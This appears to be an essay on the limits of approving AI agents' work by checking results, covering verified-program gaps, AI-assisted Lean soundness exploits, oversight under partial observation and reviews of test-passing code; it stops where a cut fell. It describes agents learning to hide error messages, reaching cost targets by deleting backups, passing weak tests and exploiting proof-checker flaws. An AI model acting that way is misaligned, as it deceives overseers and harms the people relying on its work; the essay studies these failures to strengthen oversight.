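The specifications in the vericoding benchmark came from existing collections, from documentation and from models that translated them between programming languages. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source. They judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated. In one translation, the model had replaced a missing function for splitting text into lines with a placeholder that always returned the word "dummy". One weak specification,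 for a standard operation that combines two lists of numbers, fixed only the length of the result, so a list of zeros would pass.

The experiments covered 25 combinations of language and source, which makes at most 125 outputs. With a sample that small, the true share of weak specifications could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected only tasks where a model had succeeded. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among those tasks than in the benchmark as a whole.

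*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system, LeetProof, wrote specifications for 188 programming problems from a benchmark called VERINA, and the researchers concluded that 97.4 percent matched the intent. LeetProof did well partly because it checks its drafts. It writes about ten test cases along with each specification, has another model review the draft, and then runs three checks on each test case. The input must satisfy the precondition, the expected output must satisfy the postcondition, and randomly changed versions of that output must fail the postcondition. The last check is a fallible version of Djinnlang's rule that takes little computation. In one example, random testing immediately exposed a draft that required only that an answer of "true" be justified, which a program that always answers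 "false" satisfies.

The scoring differed as well. Feng and colleagues compared each specification with the benchmark's own, using an AI prover and then manual inspection. They found 150 of the 188 (80 percent) logically equivalent, which is close to Gemini's score on Verus-SpecGym. Of the other 38, they blamed the benchmark's specification in 16 cases, found differences in preconditions that they considered harmless in 14, and judged the problem ambiguous in three. Two of the remaining specifications were stricter than necessary, and three were wrong. In Verus-SpecGym, a specification fails if it gives even one wrong verdict, including on an invalid input, so some of the 14 with harmless differences might have failed there. The problems were different too, and the random changes work well only if each input has one right answer.

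The 16 faults in the benchmark's own specifications matter as much as the 97.4 percent, because people had written and checked those specifications. Feng and colleagues found 18 more faults among the 161 specifications in a second benchmark, CLEVER. Of these 34 faults, 28 were postconditions that required too little, which is 8 percent of the 350 specifications in the two benchmarks. That is close to the 9 percent from the vericoding inspection, but the vericoding benchmark includes problems from both collections, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

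Tests that check only outputs can miss a faulty precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. Any program meets such a specification. They built the example deliberately, so it shows that the error is possible, but not that it is common.

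Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what was intended. He calls the translation of informal requests into checkable specifications intent formalization, and his example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. TiCoder can ask only about differences among its candidates, so if they all kept the remaining numbers in their original order, it would not ask whether the user wanted that.

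### What the proof takes for granted

A complete specification still leaves the overseer relying on the trusted base. Part of it is the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled program uses. lean-zip shows how errors there can undermine a verified program. It is an implementation of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of the main theorems covers any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level $k$:

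$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,k))=d.$$

One theorem proved about lean-zip is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. This theorem alone would also hold for a pair of functions that did nothing to the data, since it does not require the compressed version to be smaller. It also does not specify what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor did not produce, which is what an attacker would send. lean-zip's other proofs cover more of the compression format.

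*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent, Claude, looked for faults in a formally verified program. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

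The fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, in the function that sets aside memory for arrays of bytes. For an extremely large request, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, so the program received a tiny block and could write past its end. Every version of Lean up to that date had the fault. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. The fuzzers found that it used the sizes stated in the file without checking them, and crashed when a small file gave a size larger than the computer's memory could hold.

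The proofs were correct in both cases. The specification did not cover the archive reader, though a better one could have. The runtime was part of the trusted base, and no theorem about lean-zip could have helped there because the proofs assume that the runtime works.

### False theorems that Lean accepted

Errors in the proof checker are more serious. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of every finished proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of a single contradiction, every other statement follows logically from it, including that a given program meets its specification. Between July and September 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept false statements.

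In July, Patrick Hulin used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a flaw in Lean that could let a bad proof be accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the fix, dated 22 July. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed to run a program inside Lean during the check. Such programs could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so Lean's developers did not consider this a new danger. Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, was not affected.

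The next flaw did affect it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Kumar's proof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and the list of assumptions that Lean prints for a proof showed nothing unusual. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, according to Lean's developers, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

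On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition. Jonathan Brossard separately used the flaw to have Lean confirm that 0 = 1 (*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026). He wrote on 2 August that no stable version yet contained the fix, but Lean's release notes date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to 28 July.

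The false disproof also passed a second, independently written checker, nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not share the kernel's flaw but had a different one, also fixed at about that time, and that Kumar's proof exploited both at once. Using two checkers therefore forces a dishonest author to find two errors, which is harder but evidently possible. Brossard quotes a comment by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

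In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which gives a "proof" a few lines long. The theorem is true, but its genuine proof took mathematicians more than 350 years to find, and Anthropic's version for Lean runs to 13 million lines. The company stresses that the kernel was not at fault. A low-level function for extracting part of a text gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition required, and the false proof used both results to derive a contradiction. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. The developers fixed the memory fault behind it in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

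This time Lean's printed list of assumptions contained a warning. When a proof uses the results of compiled code as evidence, Lean adds an entry to the list showing that the proof relies on the compiler. An overseer who accepted only proofs without that entry would have rejected this one.

### Can the gaps be found and repaired?

Verification researchers answer that the gaps are few and that people can find and fix them. The lean-zip results support this, since more than 100 million runs revealed two faults, both outside the code that the proofs covered. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! sums this up as "Verification works where it is applied" and compares the results with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. That study found errors in the unverified parts of the compiler but none in the verified stages that optimise code.

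The repairs in Lean were also quick and general. One corrected kernel protects everyone who installs it, and the owners of older proofs can recheck them with it, as Brossard advises. Ordinary software has no comparable way to quickly recheck years of past approvals. Trail of Bits also recommends using alternative kernels and lean4lean, a project to reimplement Lean's checker in Lean.

Weak specifications can be repaired too. Of the 16 faults in VERINA, 15 had been dealt with by the time Feng and colleagues wrote. Changing one arrow corrected the specification for shared elements, and adding one clause is enough to require that a sort be stable. Each property that $Q$ omits has a name and a known way to state it, though running time needs a different form of statement.

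The argument is stronger for the trusted base than for the specification. Anyone can list the components that a Lean proof depends on and test them, replace them or write a second version. Nobody has such a list of what users care about. The C standard left the order of tied records open for decades, and the glibc maintainers learned how many programs depended on glibc's order only after changing it. Sorting is about as well understood as any task in computing, so omissions in a specification for a newer or stranger task are likely to be harder to list.

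A fault also can't be repaired until someone notices it. People looked closely at Kumar's proof because it was presented as settling a famous open problem, and at Trail of Bits' because it was absurdly short. A forged proof that a payroll program meets its specification would not attract attention for either reason, and an overseer who approved the program because the verifier accepted the proof would have no reason to look.

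## Why does the argument stop at actions in the open world?

An overseer can always recheck a finished program with a better tool, and she can see both things that its specification relates, the list that went in and the list that came out. She can do neither with an action in the open world, which changes the state of the world and leaves her with only a few readings of the new state. After the cloud agent has finished, that state includes every server and stored file in the account and every person or program that relies on them, but she sees only a number on an invoice.

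Let $s$ be the state after the work and $O(s)$ what the overseer observes of it. Let $A$ now be the set of states she would accept if she knew everything about them, and $S$ the set of observations that pass her check. Approval is safe if

$$\{s : O(s)\in S\}\subseteq A,$$

which means that every state that could produce a passing observation is acceptable. For the sorting routine this is the old condition, because the overseer sees everything her specification mentions. For the cloud bill it fails. Suppose two states look the same, so that $O(s_1)=O(s_2)$, but she would accept only $s_1$. Any rule that works from the observation must give both the same verdict. She can approve both or reject both, and no cleverer rule will help, because the rule never receives the information that separates them.

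Suppose some of the company's servers sit mostly idle, and smaller ones would cost $21,000 a month less. The company also spends $21,000 a month on backups. The agent can reach its target by resizing the idle servers, which requires measuring the load on hundreds of machines for long enough to catch the busy days, choosing a smaller size for each, and restarting them when nobody is using them. Or it can delete the backups with a few commands. Either way, the next bill is $79,000 and the website still works. But deleting the backups leaves the company worse off immediately, even if no disk ever fails, just as a house without insurance is worse to own even if it never catches fire.

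An agent optimised to lower the bill has no reason to prefer resizing to deletion, because both earn the same score. Smaller considerations favour deletion, which is quicker and has no visible way of going wrong, whereas resizing can leave a server too small, slowing the website and bringing complaints. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to choose deletion.

If the overseer asked for an itemised bill, she could see that storage costs fell and server costs did not. She still could not tell whether the agent had deleted the backups or duplicate log files of the same size. Each better observation lets her distinguish some states that used to look alike, but not others.

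### Training on what the overseer can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an overseer with a partial view supplies the training signal. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and training makes the agent's behaviour more like the attempts they prefer. In the model, the agent sees the whole state and the human sees only observations. She forms a belief $B$ about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true value of what happened, her judgement reflects

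$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

When observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same one, training on enough comparisons recovers $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

As an invented example, suppose that when the cloud agent resizes servers, the result is worth 21 to the company. Deleting the backups is worth 100 less, or −79, because the company would give up 100 to have them back. The overseer trusts the agent, so when she sees a bill of $79,000, she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it resized servers and a 5 percent chance that it deleted backups. She values the result at $0.95\times 21+0.05\times(-79)=16$ whichever it did. She overestimates deletion by 95 and underestimates resizing by 5. If resizing also causes an occasional slowdown that she notices, its average score drops below deletion's 16, so training favours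 deletion.

Lang and colleagues define two ways an agent trained like this can go wrong, both by comparison with a truly optimal agent. The agent shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, the human overestimates its work by more than she would the optimal agent's, and its work also looks better to her. It shows *overjustification* if, on average, she underestimates its work by less than she would the optimal agent's, but its work is worth less. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

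Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Take an agent that scores best under the human's feedback but is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal agent that does not score best. Then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The reason is short. Let $J$ be an agent's average true value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ its average value as the human sees it, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ her average overestimate and underestimate. Then

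$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

The trained agent has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Either $E^+$ went up, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ went down, which is overjustification, or both. The cloud agent shows both by these definitions. It shows overjustification because the overseer slightly underestimated resizing and doesn't underestimate deletion at all. The definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests, since it covers quietly deleting backups.

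Under the theorem, a partial view does no harm if the truly best agent also looks best to the human. Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and the human reads only a log. In one, the agent can discard error messages. If the human thinks this unlikely, a silent log looks better to her than a visible error message, and the agent learns to hide failures. The trained agent stopped hiding them at exactly the calculated level of suspicion.

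In the other task, suspicion also causes a problem. A successful installation prints nothing by default, so a human who takes missing output to mean a skipped installation teaches the agent to produce long logs that she doesn't want. If she is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation.

Telling the training software what the human can see and how she interprets it helps in some cases. With a simulated human, the corrected method found the truly best behaviour in three of four experimental settings, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But sometimes the human's feedback lacks the necessary information. From the overseer's reaction to a $79,000 bill, the software can learn only that 95 percent of one value plus 5 percent of another equals 16. The values 21 and −79 fit, but so do 11 and 111, which would make deleting the backups the better choice.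 No amount of further feedback about the bill can rule out the second pair.

Lang and colleagues also consider an overseer who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. Her judgements would be correct on average even if she observed nothing. For example, if she knows that the agent always deletes backups, a smaller bill won't fool her. But approving work on its results is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

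### What happens to the things nobody measures

The cloud agent had two ways to reach the same score, and the harmful one happened to be easier. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which optimising an incomplete measure must eventually do harm. The argument depends on trade-offs. When resources are limited, an optimiser can improve what the measure includes by taking resources from anything the measure leaves out.

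For example, suppose an agent can spread 12 units over three goods, and each good is worth the square root of its amount. The overseer measures only the first two. If the agent starts with most of the units in the third good and moves them steadily into the others, the values change like this:

| Amounts of the three goods | Measured value (first two) | True value (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
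| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The measured value rises at every step. The true value also rises at first, so an overseer who audited the early results would find that the measure worked well. After 4, 4, 4 the measured value rises from 4 to 4.9 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Optimising the first two improved the total and then ruined it. The same eventually happened with every other pair.

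In their general model, the human cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can mention only $J<L$ of them to the agent. She prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. Their first theorem shows that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the human had mentioned.

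The lowest possible value need not be a disaster. In the table, the third good cannot go below zero, so the true value never falls below 4.9. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the true value falls below any chosen level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Suppose the third good is money, worth exactly its amount, and the agent can borrow up to 100 units. The agent can then move from 4, 4, 4 to 56, 56, −100, which raises the measured value from 4 to about 15 and lowers the true value from 8 to about −85.

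The result holds for any method of optimisation, so it doesn't depend on the agent's motives, but it assumes that the agent optimises its measure as far as possible. The head of infrastructure asked for a 20 percent saving, and an agent that stops there has no reason to cut everything in the account. A fixed target therefore removes much of the extreme optimisation that these theorems assume, but it doesn't help the overseer tell which 20 percent the agent removed.

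Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is for the human to update the measure at regular intervals as the situation changes, so that the agent keeps working on whatever currently matters most. They prove that this brings steady improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too fast. In their model, however, the human sees the full state each time she updates the measure, which the overseer of the cloud account can't do. The second is to make the agent hold constant every attribute the measure leaves out. A higher measured value then always means a higher true value, provided that somebody can enforce the restriction.

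### The frame problem

The restriction is a frame condition like those in verified programs, extended to the whole world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the difficulty with such conditions in 1969, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. They wanted to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation. To complete the proof, they had to add that after looking up the number, the caller still has his telephone and the other person is still at home. In general, every action needs a statement like this for every fact it doesn't change. With 500 actions and 10,000 facts, that could mean five million statements.

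McCarthy's later paper *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change", where a fluent is a fact that can vary between situations. One remedy he and Hayes considered was to list what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. Dafny's list of the objects a method may modify works this way, and Dafny's verifier can check the list because the method can change memory only through a language whose rules are built into the verifier.

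Nobody can check the presumption for the cloud account. Suppose the agent truthfully reports that it deleted one storage volume and changed nothing else in the account. The accounting department may have a program outside the account that reads that volume every December. No record connects the two, so comparing the account before and after the deletion would not show that the deletion had broken the program.

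The condition that nothing else change is also far too strict if taken literally. Resizing a server restarts it, clears its temporary files and changes how fast each report runs, so the overseer would have to reject the careful agent's work too. She wants nothing else *that matters* to change, but to check that, she needs a list of what matters, which she could not write down in the first place.

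### From artifact to action

The same piece of work can be an artifact when it is tested and an action when it is deployed. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers was an artifact while the researchers ran their 13 tests. Merging it into LLVM's standard library was an action, because it changed the behaviour of many programs that nobody had listed. The tests still guaranteed that those programs would receive sorted numbers, but they could not show whether any program depended on another property of the old routine. Some programs, for example, had depended on the order in which glibc's sort left tied records.

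*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, argues that only a simple loop separates an AI tool from an agent. Once the tool is available, somebody can ask it what action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run it again and again. An overseer who approves a program that writes commands may therefore have approved the commands as well.

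Conversely, an action in a closed simulation is nearly an artifact, as a chess move is, because the overseer can see the whole state. If the cloud agent practises on a simulated account, the overseer can copy the account's file beforehand, compare every field afterwards, and find the missing backups. Some of this advantage carries over to real systems. The overseer can ask the agent for a script instead of giving it access, run the script on a copy of the account, and temporarily keep whatever it deletes. Each precaution makes more of the state visible or the action easier to undo, but the copy will still lack the accounting department's program.

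### Writing the world into the specification

Some researchers think the overseer should model the surroundings too. In Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, seventeen researchers propose that AI systems for critical uses should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
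- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A world model makes it possible to verify how outcomes relate to inputs, not only how outputs relate to them. The guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI system, so people can still approve its work without understanding it. But they must be able to trust the world model, and ideally to understand it.

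Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level has no world model. Above it come a black-box simulator learned from data, models that human experts have audited, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a routine sorts every list belongs near the top, since it doesn't depend on anything outside the program and its trusted base. Their examples show how much more the model must contain as a task moves into the world.

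| Task | What the specification requires | What the world model describes |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The two programs are equivalent, and the new one lacks certain security flaws | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | A ranked set of rules, with a smaller core to keep when conditions are unfamiliar | The car, other road users, the weather, and people's preferences |
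| Helping in a home | Household tasks done without harm to anyone | Many layouts of homes and the robot's limits |
| Giving medical advice | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and the patient's surroundings |

For the cloud account, the model would have to record which people and programs use each server and file. The specification might require that every service keep answering requests and that the company be able to restore every database. A plan to delete the backups would violate the specification, so the verifier would reject it before the agent acted.

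### Can the model be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a plan of a thousand steps, that guarantee is only 37 percent if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, but 99.9 percent if it is one in a million. So the guarantee is useful only if someone can establish that $\epsilon$ is tiny, and that takes evidence about the world because no proof about the model can establish it.

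Another way to allow for uncertainty is to list in the model everything people might do and require the plan to be safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The list has to be long enough to include what people actually do and short enough to leave the agent something to do. If the list includes the possibility that any employee might need any file tomorrow, the agent cannot delete the backups, but it cannot delete the duplicate logs either.

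They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But causing harm can take much less knowledge than ruling it out. The cloud agent needs only a price list to see that deleting the backups saves money, while certifying that the deletion is harmless requires knowing about the program that runs in December.

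Their last and strongest answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down where people can inspect them. The maintainer of Hypothesis accepts a role for formal verification but objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. The two sides disagree partly about whether a mathematical model makes that question easier to answer or just harder to read.

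*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues against the framework at greater length. Its central claim is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. One of its examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the lander's code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

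The essay's other main example is a proof that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful. According to the essay, finding out what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. According to a reply published with the essay, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more feasible, because a program can compare each requested sequence with a list. This avoids the need to model the body, but the guarantee covers only the sequences on the list and leaves out every harmful one that nobody has identified yet.

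The essay also describes the framework's advocates as mostly promising failure rates of zero. That is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit which improves with more computation. But allowing these weaker guarantees makes the framework's results more like ordinary engineering estimates, which depend on the model's past performance.

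### What people have built

The best-funded test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme that Dalrymple launched at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards artifacts. ARIA (2025) announced in November that it had called off the selection process for one of the programme's technical areas and would widen another. The second area had focused on assurance for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. It would now develop tools for mathematical assurance in general, including the verification of software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" can produce "formally verified artifacts".

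ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page attributes the change to the rapid progress of leading AI systems and names cybersecurity as the field where the agency wants to demonstrate the tools. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. None of this shows that modelling the world had failed, so the change is only weak evidence against the original plan. The work also continues, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a call for proposals that runs from 4 September to 31 October 2026. But the programme now aims to build the kind of product for which checking results works best.

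*Provably Safe AI*, a talk arguing that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, also gives an example of a proof about an artifact. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. Whether the code adds correctly does not depend on anything in the outside world.

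Verified artifacts can still limit what an agent does in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with devices whose specifications are simple, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware with a remote off switch. The equivalent for the cloud account would be a small, verified program that sits between the agent and the provider and refuses every command to delete a backup. The overseer could approve that program on its proof, without modelling the company. It would stop this agent from taking the shortcut she had thought of, but it would not protect the volume that the accounting department needs in December, because nobody had told her that the volume mattered.

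## What harm can a good result hide?

Anything the agent changes beyond the requested result is a side effect. Many side effects, such as losing temporary files when a server is resized, are harmless. An overseer who checks results can miss the harmful ones because her specification does not mention them, because she cannot see them, or because they affect someone else.

Suppose the company pays $3,000 a month to log who signs in to its servers and what they do there, and the agent switches the log off. Anyone who opens the settings page can see this, but the overseer's check only compares two totals. This harms the company immediately, because its security staff can no longer tell who has been on its servers. Once someone has thought of this problem, the overseer can rule it out by adding a clause to her specification.

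A longer specification does not help with effects the overseer cannot observe. To decide which files are worth keeping, the agent might open thousands of them, including staff medical records, and send extracts to an outside service that sorts documents. This would leave every file in place, so no clause about the final state of the account would catch it. The overseer would need a log of what the agent read and sent, and someone has to set up that logging before the agent starts.

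In other cases the overseer sees the effect and does not mind it. Some cloud providers let customers pass download costs on to the people downloading. If the company publishes weather measurements that university researchers use, the agent can turn this setting on and cut the bill by $2,000, which the researchers will pay instead. In the case for checking results, acceptable work means work the overseer would accept, so her approval can be sound and still leave the researchers worse off. Better observation will not change this unless the researchers have a say or somebody requires her to count their costs.

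One act can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, the overseer doesn't see the storage volume that the accounting department reads every December, and its loss harms other people.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Software is the easiest place to measure what a specification leaves out, because the tests serve as a written specification and an expert can read the whole result. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared tests with expert review.

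METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the testing library Hypothesis. The changes had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. METR scored the agent's work with tests the agent never saw, which the human developers had written for their own versions of the changes. The agent's average pass rate was 38 percent, plus or minus 19 points.

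METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could accept as it stood, though four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke the project's rules on formatting or types, and two had other faults that made the code hard to maintain. One of the four did not implement the requested function correctly. By the researchers' own very rough estimate, a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task.

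Four passing attempts by one model are weak evidence. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the study appeared as *METR Research Update*, noted the small numbers and called Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses part of this objection with more tasks, five models, and reviewers who maintain the projects.

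The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Automatic tests decide whether an AI's fix works. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each fix.

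The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so expert judgement is a noisy standard. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones.

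The tests were mostly too weak, and rarely too strict. The 31 failed fixes covered 27 problems, and only one of these problems had a fix that the tests rejected but a maintainer considered valid.

The maintainers gave their main reason for each fix they rejected. Some fixes did not solve the problem, some solved it but broke other code in the project, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Breaking other code is most like the cloud agent's side effects. Bad style does less harm, mostly to whoever has to change the code next.

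METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults in the agents' work, and it does not conclude that the agents were incapable of doing better. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR also found that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely significant and mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

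### People who look and still miss it

The maintainers found these faults because they knew their projects and METR had asked them to review the code. A person who uses an agent for her own work is in a different position, because the agent has just told her the job is finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice faults in that position.

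Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a blatant defect that made the provided checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

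In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds. In the silent version, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the 12 people who received this version fixed it. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping class times, and the faulty version also merged back-to-back classes that did not overlap. Only one person in 12 fixed that.

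Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. Of 71 silent defects they fixed 28, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
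| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by other routes. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everybody did some extra checking, but much of it was rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Those who failed at this stage did not know which requirement to examine, which is also the problem facing the author of an incomplete specification. Five others had the evidence on their screens but did not understand what it meant.

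The researchers separated perceived oversight (how careful and successful people believed they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Perceived and effective oversight often didn't match. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, at 4.14 against 3.49. Time was a clearer sign, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

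Skill and warning both seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. The share fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after participants saw how their first-round solutions had done. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the researchers treat the drop as suggestive. If overseers do relax after a single good result, that would be a serious problem when they oversee agents that are right most of the time.

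The researchers planted the defects in short tasks, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to call for much effort. People may check more carefully when they have to live with the result. But real projects are much larger, which makes thorough checking harder.

### Agents on the live internet

Nobody depended on the code in these experiments, but a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) affected people outside the test. The institute ran 122 attempts with seven models to measure how well AI agents solve cyber-security challenges. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

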